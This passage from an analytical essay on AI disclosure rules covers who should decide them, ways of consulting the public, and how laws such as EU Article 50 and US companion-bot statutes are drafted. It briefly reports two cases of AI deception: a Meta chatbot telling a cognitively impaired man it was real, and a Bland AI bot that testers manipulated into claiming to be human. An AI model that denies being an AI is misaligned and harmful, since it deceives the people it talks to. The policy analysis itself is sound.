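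The comparison with food labels makes an opening notice look easier to defend legally than it is, because labeling rules apply to sellers, and US law gives commercial speech less protection than political or artistic speech. A bot that posts satire isn't selling anything, so a state that required it to identify itself couldn't count on courts applying the more lenient test for commercial speech.

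## Who should decide, and how to consult the public

A regulator can be right about what a disclosure notice would do, and about whether people deserve one, and still lack the right to decide for everyone else. That right comes from consent, an election, or powers that an elected body has delegated, and each of these covers only some decisions. Consultation can improve a decision and make people more willing to accept it, but it doesn't by itself give the regulator the right to decide.

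### Why involve lay people at all

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three arguments for lay participation in decisions about risk. The substantive argument is that the decisions turn out better, because lay people notice things specialists miss. The instrumental argument is that people accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it. The normative argument is that leaving such decisions to specialists is incompatible with democracy, because people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them.

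The case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers supports the substantive argument, since officials would have designed a better experiment if they had listened to the farmers. But the argument works best for groups with relevant experience. For the public at large, it depends on the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, which often don't hold.

The instrumental argument is weak on its own. A company that consults receptionists only to stop them complaining has no reason to change anything, and receptionists who realise this may trust the company less. The normative argument applies even if the specialists learn nothing from the consultation, but it leaves open how large a part people should have, whether a hearing, a vote or a veto.

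A year earlier, Fiorino complained in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that Americans influenced national decisions about risk mostly through organised interest groups. He wrote that researchers were testing ways for officials to talk to the public but hardly studied ways for the public to talk back. AI rules have the same problem, because hair salons, unlike technology companies and campaign groups, don't employ people to comment on bills.

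### Why knowing better isn't enough

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "I know best" to "I should decide" the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound (2006), he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, another of his essays, compares government with medicine, where a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must rest on something other than consent or expertise.

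As the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains, Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of them than others. He denies that this knowledge gives those citizens authority. To have authority, they would need a justification acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, though it need not be acceptable to people whose views are "crazy or vicious".

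Estlund thinks no group of experts could pass this test. Any such group might share a bias that nobody has yet identified, just as people once failed to check for biases of race or gender. He doesn't have to show that the bias exists, only that a reasonable person could suspect it. A receptionist could reasonably suspect bias in a panel of engineers, many of whom work for companies that make automated calls.

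Jason Brennan is a philosopher who defends "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that expertise isn't a sufficient reason for holding power, but argues that ignorance and irrationality are reasons for not holding it. He compares voters to jurors. A defendant could fairly object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to careless voters for the same reason. He concludes that uninformed and irrational people shouldn't be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

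The jury comparison has some force, because a careless vote for a disclosure rule burdens other people. But someone would have to write and mark the voting test, and people who failed could reasonably suspect bias, so Estlund's objection still applies. The comparison also supports a milder remedy than Brennan's, because the usual answer to an ignorant jury is to make sure that jurors hear the evidence, not to replace them with legal experts.

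Other philosophers have looked for replies that don't depend on what reasonable people could accept. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if obeying the expert doesn't lead to much the same problem. It often would, since someone who can't judge whether notices reduce fraud may be no better at judging which specialist to obey (Goldman's problem of the novice and two experts).

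*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, but notes that the available options may depend on who is choosing. Businesses might follow a rule if their legislature passed it but evade it if a panel of engineers imposed it. In that case, a second-best rule from the legislature could do more good than the panel's ideal one.

Brennan's argument is weakest on disclosure, because much of that dispute is about what people want to know, and receptionists aren't ignorant about that.

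### What a legislature, a regulator and a developer may decide

| Body | Source of its authority | What it may decide alone | What it must justify to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elected legislature | Election | Whether people's wish to know deserves a legal duty | The burden on those who lose by the rule |
| Expert regulator | Powers that the legislature delegates | Technical questions, such as which wording people notice | Any choice between competing values |
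| Private developer | Ownership, and its customers' agreement | Its own stricter practice, such as adding a notice | Costs to people who never agreed to anything |

Winning an election doesn't settle questions of fact, so a legislature that defends a disclosure notice as a way to prevent fraud should give the companies that must comply some evidence that the notice works.

A legislature and a regulator could use the formula for inductive risk to divide the work. The legislature decides how much worse it is to miss a real harm than to adopt a pointless rule. If it thinks missing the harm is four times worse, the rule is worth having once the probability of harm exceeds 20%. The regulator's specialists then estimate that probability. Legislators rarely state such a ratio, so the regulator usually has to choose one. It should publish its choice so that elected politicians can overrule it.

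The EPA tried a similar division in the 1980s, separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do. According to Fiorino, the agency conceded that scientists' assumptions could greatly affect the assessment, so it opened those assumptions to public scrutiny.

A developer can usually adopt a stricter practice without asking anyone. Google, for example, needed no one's permission to add a notice to Duplex. Leaving the notice out requires a justification, as Estlund's comparison with medicine shows. The customer who asks for a table has agreed to Google's terms, but the receptionist who answers has not, so Google can't rely on consent when it decides what the receptionist may know. It has to offer a reason the receptionist could accept.

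The same applies, less strongly, to users of a large chatbot. They have agreed to its terms, but few have read them, and people who need the chatbot for work can't easily refuse. For the Ada Lovelace Institute study *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton discussed what AI for the public good would mean. They wanted more control over how AI enters their lives, and better ways for communities to make that choice. The group is small, but Pew's surveys also found that most US adults want more control.

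### What a majority may not impose

A vote shows how many people are on each side, but not how much each of them stands to gain or lose. Suppose that in a state of a million people, 600,000 want every AI voice to be identified as AI, and each would value this at $1 a year. Suppose also that 10,000 others have speech impairments and use an AI voice to make calls, and that the rule would cost each of them $100 a year in lost work and embarrassment. The rule would easily win a vote, even though its annual cost would be $1 million and its annual benefit only $600,000. A realistic remedy is to exempt people who use AI to speak for themselves, which would remove nearly all the cost and keep nearly all the benefit.

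Some demands fail because of the reason behind them. Suppose most people in a town want a label on every message written with AI translation. Nearly all the burden would fall on immigrants. Immigrants could accept concern about translation errors as a reason for the label, but Estlund's test excludes a desire to know who is foreign, however many people share it. People who want to know who is foreign will often claim to be worried about errors. A regulator could check by asking whether they also want labels on messages that AI has rewritten for native speakers, since those may contain errors too.

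If a majority is mistaken about the facts, its members should hear the correction and then answer again. Suppose support for a notice falls from 80% to 30% once people learn how rare the relevant fraud is. A legislature that passed the rule anyway would be giving people something they no longer want. A law that rests on a mistake can still be binding, because otherwise anyone could ignore a law by disputing the evidence for it, but the mistake is a reason to repeal it.

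### Ways of consulting people

| Method | Who is heard | What they learn | Who sets the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion poll | A sample that can match the population | Little beyond the question itself | Whoever pays for the poll |
| Public comment | People and organisations that choose to write | Whatever they find out for themselves | The body proposing the rule, though people can raise other points |
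| Mini-public | A small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot | Evidence from specialists, over days or months | The sponsor, though members usually write their own recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | A larger sample, often several hundred people | A briefing, group discussion and answers from experts | The organisers |

A deliberative poll is a kind of mini-public whose members don't have to agree on anything. Organisers survey a sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion. If support for a notice falls from 80% to 70% among participants and from 80% to 78% in the control group, deliberation accounts for about eight points of the fall.

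Deliberative polling shows what people think after hearing the arguments, which may differ from what the wider public thinks. It is a better guide than an ordinary poll to whether people would still want a rule after learning about its drawbacks, but an ordinary poll is better for predicting their immediate reaction.

The Harvard scientist Harvey Brooks, whose argument Fiorino summarises, thought that lay people should be able to study an issue in depth and question experts while being shielded from lobbyists and the press. Referendums don't meet these conditions. Brooks suggested lay juries or citizens' commissions for selected disputes, but only when an "appeal from the experts becomes necessary". This condition suits a question about error rates, but someone who objects to being deceived isn't appealing against an expert finding.

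Experts won't necessarily calm a dispute. Fiorino also describes Dorothy Nelkin's study of arguments over a nuclear plant and an airport runway, in which people trusted whichever experts supported their own side. That is a reason to let a mini-public question opposing experts together, and to expect some members to still disagree afterwards. In National Academies guidance on risk decisions, deliberation is likewise meant to help people understand one another's views, even if they don't reach consensus.

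Choosing participants by lot helps prevent campaigners from taking most of the places, but small groups can miss small minorities. If one person in 100 relies on an AI voice to speak, a randomly chosen group of 50 has about a 60% chance of including no such person. Organisers therefore have to invite these people separately, as witnesses or extra members. They should also recruit both people who would use an automated caller and people who would answer its calls, because Fang and colleagues found that the same public gives different answers about disclosure depending on which role it takes.

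### The Cambridge citizens' board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents whether it was safe to do recombinant DNA research there, a new kind of research that joins genetic material from different organisms. Harvard planned a laboratory for it at P3, the second-strictest of four levels of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute, records that the university announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came.

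In June a weekly paper ran a cover story about the laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), city manager James Sullivan explained who would sit on the board. Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted scientists, but he replied that scientists were the ones in dispute, and that it would be hard to find any who hadn't already made up their minds. So he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nurse, a structural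 engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and a nun who worked at a hospital.

Sullivan didn't choose the board by lottery, and it wasn't wholly neutral. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, was a Tufts University academic aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group that had warned about the research.

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants, ask the universities' safety committees for reports, obtain laboratory plans and answer residents' questions. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides.

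In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with precautions beyond the national guidelines. The council turned these into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test newly made organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect any that survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. The council banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 and set up a permanent committee to oversee the rest. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci, who had fought for a complete ban, voted for the ordinance.

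Scientists on opposite sides of the dispute praised the board. The biologist George Wald said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself", The Harvard Crimson reported, and Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. But David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that Cambridge's rules forbade experiments the national guidelines allowed.

The rules didn't drive biotechnology away. About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance helped anchor the industry. When Biogen chose the city in 1980, one of its executives noted that the city had already settled its fight over rules, while the rules in neighbouring towns were still uncertain. But Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, so the company might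 have chosen Cambridge even with laxer rules.

The board's narrow remit is a warning for disputes about disclosure. Its members said the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were beyond the scope of their charge, so they didn't assess moral objections to it. A citizens' board that could consider only the harm from undisclosed AI callers would have to ignore the objections of people who simply don't want to be fooled.

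### GM Nation

Britain's debate about GM crops in the summer of 2003 was far larger but had less influence. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, an advisory commission had asked for it, and the government promised to consider the public's views when deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially.

The same team describes the procedure in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005). The organisers first held nine workshops so that ordinary people's concerns could shape the questions. Over six weeks from 3 June, about 20,000 people then attended more than 600 meetings, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires. Anyone could attend or fill in a questionnaire. As a check, 77 people recruited to reflect the population met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the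 subject and met again.

Participants in the debate were widely uneasy about GM crops, and few supported growing them soon. An opposition MP later told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed them. But when the evaluators commissioned a representative survey, 36% of respondents were opposed, 13% were in favour and 39% were undecided, according to figures reproduced by GMWatch, a campaign site.

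The debate collected almost 27 times as many responses as the survey, which interviewed 1,363 people, but the larger number didn't make up for the fact that participants selected themselves. The debate's results matched the survey's on the direction of opinion, since 73% of those in the survey who took a side were opposed, but exaggerated its strength. Many people were both worried and interested. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% of people in the survey thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, while at least four in ten agreed that GM crops could bring various benefits in future.

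The GM industry's trade body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the responses. GMWatch pointed out that the body's chairman had sat on the debate's steering group and had recorded no dissent in its report.

The organisers couldn't give participants all the evidence they needed. In a press release on GMWatch (2003), a campaigner complained that the debate would close before the government had published its review of the science or the results of its farm trials. The trial results mattered most, because the government later relied on them.

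The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the decision in March 2004. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that the government opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, because of their effects on wildlife, and approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions. Asked what the debate had been for, Beckett said it was meant to explore people's concerns and questions and was never a referendum. She said the government's plans for strong regulation and clear labelling reflected what people wanted.

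That is a fair defence in principle, since a government can listen to people and still disagree with them. In practice, Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence and that its results had no clear input into the policy. *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2004) reported that by mid-April farmers had no realistic prospect of growing any GM crop commercially for several years, because the maize had been withdrawn as well. The consultation seems to have had little to do with opponents getting the outcome they wanted.

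Beckett also mentioned a suggestion that people who started without firm views became more hostile as they learned more. A government that hopes to win people over by informing them through a consultation may be disappointed.

### What AI companies have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a set of principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "public constitution", trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles was equally capable and showed less social bias in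 tests.

Anthropic called this method Collective Constitutional AI. It let participants shape the agenda more than most polls do, but they voted alone and heard no evidence. The model was an experiment, though Anthropic later added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how OpenAI's models should behave. The company compared the answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour. People mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. It also released the data so outsiders can check the answers. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so it consulted the public without sharing control. A thousand people also can't represent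 every country where the models are used.

Meta's 2023 exercise came closest to addressing disclosure. Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots for the company, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants thought chatbots could be humanlike as long as people were informed. Participants favoured this disclosure norm after hearing arguments, so the finding is better evidence than an ordinary poll provides. The finding leaves open whether one notice at the start is enough.

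The result doesn't seem to have changed much. In the case Luria described, a Meta chatbot told a cognitively impaired man that it was real, and he died more than a year after the forum. The chat did carry a notice that an AI had written the messages, so Meta complied if participants had meant only that such a notice should appear somewhere on the screen. But they probably also expected the chatbot not to contradict it.

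Later forums have moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) brought together 503 people in India and the United States, with support from companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Its guiding questions were how agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that people will use agents, and the second covers only users' views. Someone who has to deal with other people's agents, such as a receptionist, would want to start with a different question.

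*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, which also worked on the forum, comes closer to the receptionist's concern. It warns that as agents make bookings and negotiate, the line between acting *for* someone and acting *as* them begins to blur. Stanford plans to widen the discussion in a 2026 forum with more companies (Freeman Spogli Institute, 2026), which could also include the people who answer agents' calls.

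Deliberative polls can also inform legislation. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, and compared them with control groups. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people, so we can learn little about chatbots from the results. The margin of error is about seven points for the national group and 14 for Colorado, so legislators there could rely only on large majorities among their own residents.

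### How to tell that a consultation has failed

The clearest sign of a failed consultation is that the sponsor has already decided what to do. Before taking part, people can ask which answers would change what the company or regulator does. If nobody can name any, or if the product launches next week, the consultation is publicity. The AI researchers in University College London's survey preferred to involve the public once a technology is being applied, when the most important choices may already have been made.

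It can be hard to tell when a decision was made. Leaked minutes showed that British ministers had settled on approving GM maize weeks before they told Parliament, and had noted that the public was unlikely to be receptive. The meeting took place months after the debate had reported, so the minutes show only that ministers overrode its findings, which they had never promised to follow. They don't prove critics' claim that the debate was a sham.

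A consultation can also fail because participants don't see the evidence on both sides. Anyone running a mini-public on automated calls should let critics and companies read the briefing in advance, and should publish any unresolved objections. The briefing should describe both the lost sales in Luo's experiment and Google's years of running Duplex with a notice.

The organisers should state in advance what would count as success. The evaluators of GM Nation received the organisers' list of objectives only after the first workshop, and found most of them, such as being "innovative", too vague to measure.

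Finally, participants should be able to find out what happened to their recommendations. In Cambridge, they could compare their eight recommendations with the text of the ordinance. A sponsor that keeps the final decision should explain, by a promised date, why it accepts or rejects each recommendation. For example, if a mini-public wanted every automated call to open with a 20-second statement, a company could reasonably refuse, as long as it published a trial showing how many people hung up before the statement ended.

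## Writing a disclosure rule and reviewing it

A legislature that requires a notice must also specify which systems have to give it, when, how often and in what words. If the rule is badly drafted, the notice can fail to reach people who are mistaken about whether they are dealing with AI and annoy people who already know.

Lawmakers have made these choices in different ways. The broadest duty is in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. In the US, California passed a law on online bots in 2018, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The main differences show up in five of these laws:

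| Law | Systems covered | First notice | Reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2018 | Online bots that promote a sale or a vote | Needed only if the bot's user means to deceive | None |
| California, companion law | Companion chatbots | Needed if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours for known minors |
| New York, companion law | Companion chatbots | Always, though once a day is enough | Every three hours |
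| Washington, from 2027 | Companion chatbots | Always | Every three hours, or hourly for minors |
| EU, Article 50 | AI systems that deal directly with people | Always, unless the AI is obvious | In riskier settings |

In late October 2026 New York added a second law, which bans certain chatbot behaviour towards minors and doesn't rely on notices.

### Which systems

California's 2018 law has the narrowest scope. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks it only by using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, with the intent to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company whose bot passes for human but describes its loans accurately probably stays within the law. Such a narrow rule does not restrict satire or poetry and is easier to defend in court.

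The law also applies only to online accounts, so it doesn't cover a booking call. *AB 410* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the state's separate rule for prerecorded calls. A live person must first name the business, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording, and say if it uses an artificial voice. The bill the committee was analysing would have made every bot identify itself, whatever its purpose. It stalled in another committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

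The companion laws instead cover systems based on the relationship they form with users. This targets the products that worry people most, but legislators have found it hard to define the boundary. Most of the 12 laws cover only humanlike bots that sustain a relationship over several conversations, while five cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All except Hawaii's exempt business or other narrow uses. The laws therefore offer little or no help to a receptionist who answers an automated booking call.

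The EU's rule covers that call. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, list making bookings among the tasks in which an AI agent must disclose that it is an AI. The agent must also say on whose behalf it is acting, so the receptionist knows who is responsible for the booking. This second duty has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has read too much into the text.

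A drafter must also decide who is responsible for disclosure. The EU chose the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so one design decision can cover every business that uses the product. The California committee wanted to make whoever uses the bot responsible. Users know more about the setting, but they far outnumber providers, and a small salon may not know the law exists. The provider seems the better choice for an opening notice, as long as the law also forbids businesses that use the product from turning the notice off.

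### What triggers the notice

A company's intent to deceive is a poor test of whether its software should have to open with a notice. A company can know that its software's voice will fool people without intending to deceive anyone about what it sells, and outsiders can rarely prove what it intended.

California's companion law uses a "reasonable person" test, while Washington's requires disclosure in all contexts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Californian test avoids notices that tell people what they already know. But the company applies the test to its own product, and the test is based on a reasonable person rather than the people most likely to be confused. It might not have protected the cognitively impaired man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot if most adults would have recognised the bot as software. Washington's rule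 is easier to check because the only question is whether the notice is there, and a short notice adds little burden.

### Wording and place

The Commission suggests "You are interacting with an AI system" on a screen and "This is an AI-powered assistant" on the phone. New York's law on AI companions, *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires a statement that the user "is not communicating with a human". New York's wording is probably clearer. Human agents also use AI tools, so a busy receptionist could take "AI-powered" to mean that a person is calling with the help of software. A regulator could settle this cheaply by playing both notices to people and asking who they think is calling.

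The easiest way for a company to comply without informing anyone is to put the notice where nobody looks. The guidelines rule out several versions of this:

- a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or under layers of menus
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone or other sound with no words
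- a watermark that only software can detect

The guidelines also require the notice to come no later than the first interaction. Companies have a reason to delay it, because the bot in Luo's sales experiment lost fewer purchases when it disclosed itself towards the end of the call. But the sales saved by waiting come from customers who would not have bought if they had known earlier that they were talking to a bot, so the delay defeats the purpose of the rule.

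### Once or repeatedly

The Commission thinks a single prominent notice will probably be enough in most cases. It says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health or financial advice, and conversations with children or people in distress. It also warns that people may get used to notices and stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness".

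The guidelines don't fully follow that warning. They recommend banners, permanent badges, icons, coloured frames and greetings, often in combination, and recommend that AI agents repeat the disclosure at every key step of a task. Someone who uses five such products a day will soon stop reading any of these messages. To guard against banner blindness, a regulator should ask companies to show that people still notice the first message before requiring a second.

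The Commission wants reminders so that users stay aware they are talking to an AI. That is a weak reason for reminders in AI companions, since most of their users already seem to know.

New York and Washington chose fixed intervals, which are easy to write into software and to check, but miss many of the people legislators had in mind. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 40 minutes every night never reaches the three-hour mark. A better idea, from the guidelines, is for a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever the person seems confused about what they are talking to. This is harder to audit, but it would interrupt mainly those who might need it.

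### When a notice is worth its cost

A simple sum shows why first notices and reminders need separate treatment. Let *m* be the share of users who are mistaken about the machine, *v* the average value of correcting one of them, *c* the cost of the notice per user, and *d* the benefit that the average user loses because of it. The notice pays when

*m* × *v* > *c* + *d*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a chatbot's users think it is human, reading the notice costs each user one cent's worth of time, and the average user loses two cents' worth of benefit. The notice is worthwhile only if correcting a mistaken user is worth more than (0.01 + 0.02) ÷ 0.05, or $0.60. If the lost benefit depended on deceiving people, there is a good case for leaving it out, which lowers the threshold to 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or $0.20. Both thresholds are easy to meet if some of those users are about to confide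 in the chatbot or take its advice.

Suppose a companion chatbot sends reminders to users who have already seen the first notice, so only 0.5% are still mistaken. The reminder costs a cent of time and, because it upsets some people, five cents of lost benefit. To justify it, each correction must be worth more than (0.01 + 0.05) ÷ 0.005, or $12. The lost benefit counts this time because users who know their companion is software aren't being deceived. Even if the reminder upset nobody, each correction would have to be worth more than $2.

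Most of this difference comes from the share of users who are mistaken. If reminders appeared only for users who seemed confused, and half of them were mistaken, the threshold would fall from $12 to $0.12.

The calculation assumes everyone takes in the notice. If only half do, correcting each mistaken user has to be worth twice as much. It also uses averages, which can hide rare but serious harms. Suppose one mistaken companion user in 10,000 would come to serious harm that a reminder would prevent, and a regulator values avoiding that harm at $100,000. That adds $10 to *v*, nearly enough to justify the reminder by itself. But if the reminder caused equally serious harm to one user in two million, it would cancel the gain, because all users see the reminder and only one in 200 is mistaken. No one has the data to detect effects this rare.

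The sum leaves out some considerations. It includes what people say knowing is worth to them, but not any further claim they have not to be deceived. It treats each notice separately, although every extra one makes people more likely to ignore the next. It also omits effects on other calls. If honest software always identifies itself, people may become more trusting of a caller who gives no notice, even though that caller could be a fraudster using software. That is a reason to enforce the rule and to tell people that a missing notice doesn't prove the caller is human.

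### Exceptions, and who writes them

Article 50 makes an exception when it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The Commission interprets this to apply only when an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough for people to know that chatbots exist if they can't recognise when they are dealing with one. Coding tools available only to professional developers qualify, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if all players can tell what they are. Lifelike robotic pets and chatbots on a website's help desk don't qualify. Companies can't use the exception for a system open to the general public if vulnerable users would be less likely to realise it is an AI.

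Under this interpretation, many people will see a notice they don't need. But even if only 1–2% of users are mistaken, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a service with 100 million users would have one to two million mistaken users, so a short one-line notice seems reasonable.

The EU also exempts AI that is legally authorised to detect or investigate crime, because an undercover agent would be useless if it identified itself as AI. A police hotline that uses AI to take reports from the public must still disclose it. If a human properly reviews an AI draft and sends it, the guidelines treat the human as the other party to the conversation and require no notice. A company must still give notice if a human could have stepped in but didn't. Treating the human as the other party would also exempt people with speech impairments who use an AI voice.

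Companies also have the most to gain from influencing a rule's exceptions. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a bill Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service. The exemption could have freed Meta and Google, which build chatbots into products people already use, from reminding users that the chatbot isn't human.

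Google supported three of the bills, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role in the exemptions. A spokesperson for the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said technology lobbyists supply whole bills and then use proxy groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill. The matching text suggests a common source but doesn't identify it, and legislators often copy one another.

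One can judge the exemption without knowing who wrote it. Users are no less likely to mistake a chatbot for a person in a messaging app than elsewhere, so the exemption is unrelated to the rule's purpose. By September, Tobey and colleagues found no exceptions for business or narrow uses in Hawaii's law, so the state's legislature may have removed it.

New York drafted its second law differently. Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised the bill because it was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) exempts a customer service chatbot only if it can't respond on other topics. This is good drafting because the exemption depends on what the system can do, not on who owns it.

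But keeping companies away from the text doesn't guarantee a good law. The bill covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, and it bans 12 kinds of behaviour towards minors, including flattery, personal opinions and the use of personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. Read literally, it could stop an AI homework tutor from taking into account that a pupil had mentioned having dyslexia the day before. The Business Council of New York State called the definition of a chatbot overly broad and said the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The council represents businesses, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy non-profit, raised a similar concern, saying the law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour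 begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Companies often know best how a rule would work in practice, so a legislature should hear from them. It could publish every proposed exemption with the name of whoever proposed it and the reason they gave, and reject any that doesn't fit the rule's purpose.

### What the system must say when someone asks

The requirement to answer truthfully when asked has the strongest justification of any part of the rule. A person who asks wants to know, so answering isn't a needless interruption, and a false answer is a lie.

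Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling any user that it is human, including when the user asks (Mayer Brown, 2026). Several other states apply the same rule only to minors. The European Commission interprets Article 50 of the EU AI Act as requiring disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature.

Some developers have adopted the rule without a law requiring it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models prohibits Claude from ever denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if a business has given it another name and personality. The word "sincerely" allows for role-play, since a user who has asked Claude to play a human detective may not want it to break character. Gausen and colleagues' proposal also allows for role-play.

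Washington's text has no such allowance, so a chatbot playing the detective might break the law by saying "I'm only human". New York's second law goes further for minors and bans a chatbot from suggesting that it is even a *fictional* human. For adults, Anthropic's version seems better, with the added rule that a system should treat a question as sincere when it can't tell. Breaking character for one sentence does little harm to the story, but staying in character when the question is sincere deceives the person about what they asked.

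A developer's own rule protects people only from that developer's models, and only until the developer changes it. Other companies' bots can still mislead people about whether they are human. In 2024 the magazine WIRED tested a customer-service bot from the start-up Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. The California committee's analysis records that the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily manipulated it into claiming to be human. Legislators should therefore require companies to write disclosure instructions and to test whether the model follows them when users try to manipulate it.

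### Penalties and enforcement

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller businesses. New York's companion law allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Over a year, that comes to about $5.5 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could ignore that sum but not an EU fine of €300 million.

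New York's second law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It is unclear from the bill whether a violation is a design feature, a conversation or a single message. The maximum penalty for a feature used in 10,000 conversations would be $250 million if each conversation counts, but $25,000 if the feature counts once. A drafter should settle this in the text, because companies can't plan around a penalty that might vary by a factor of 10,000.

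States also differ over who may sue. Republican-led states rely on their attorneys general, while Democratic-led ones lean towards lawsuits by consumers (Miller 2026, *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines*). Critics of relying on attorneys general told Transformer that their offices often lack the staff to enforce such laws. Commercial interests have argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. Neither approach works well when a notice is missing, because people who never learn that they were talking to a machine don't complain or sue. New York's complaints website has the same weakness. A regulator needs to place test calls and open test chats itself, and ask the system whether it is human.

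### Reviewing the rule

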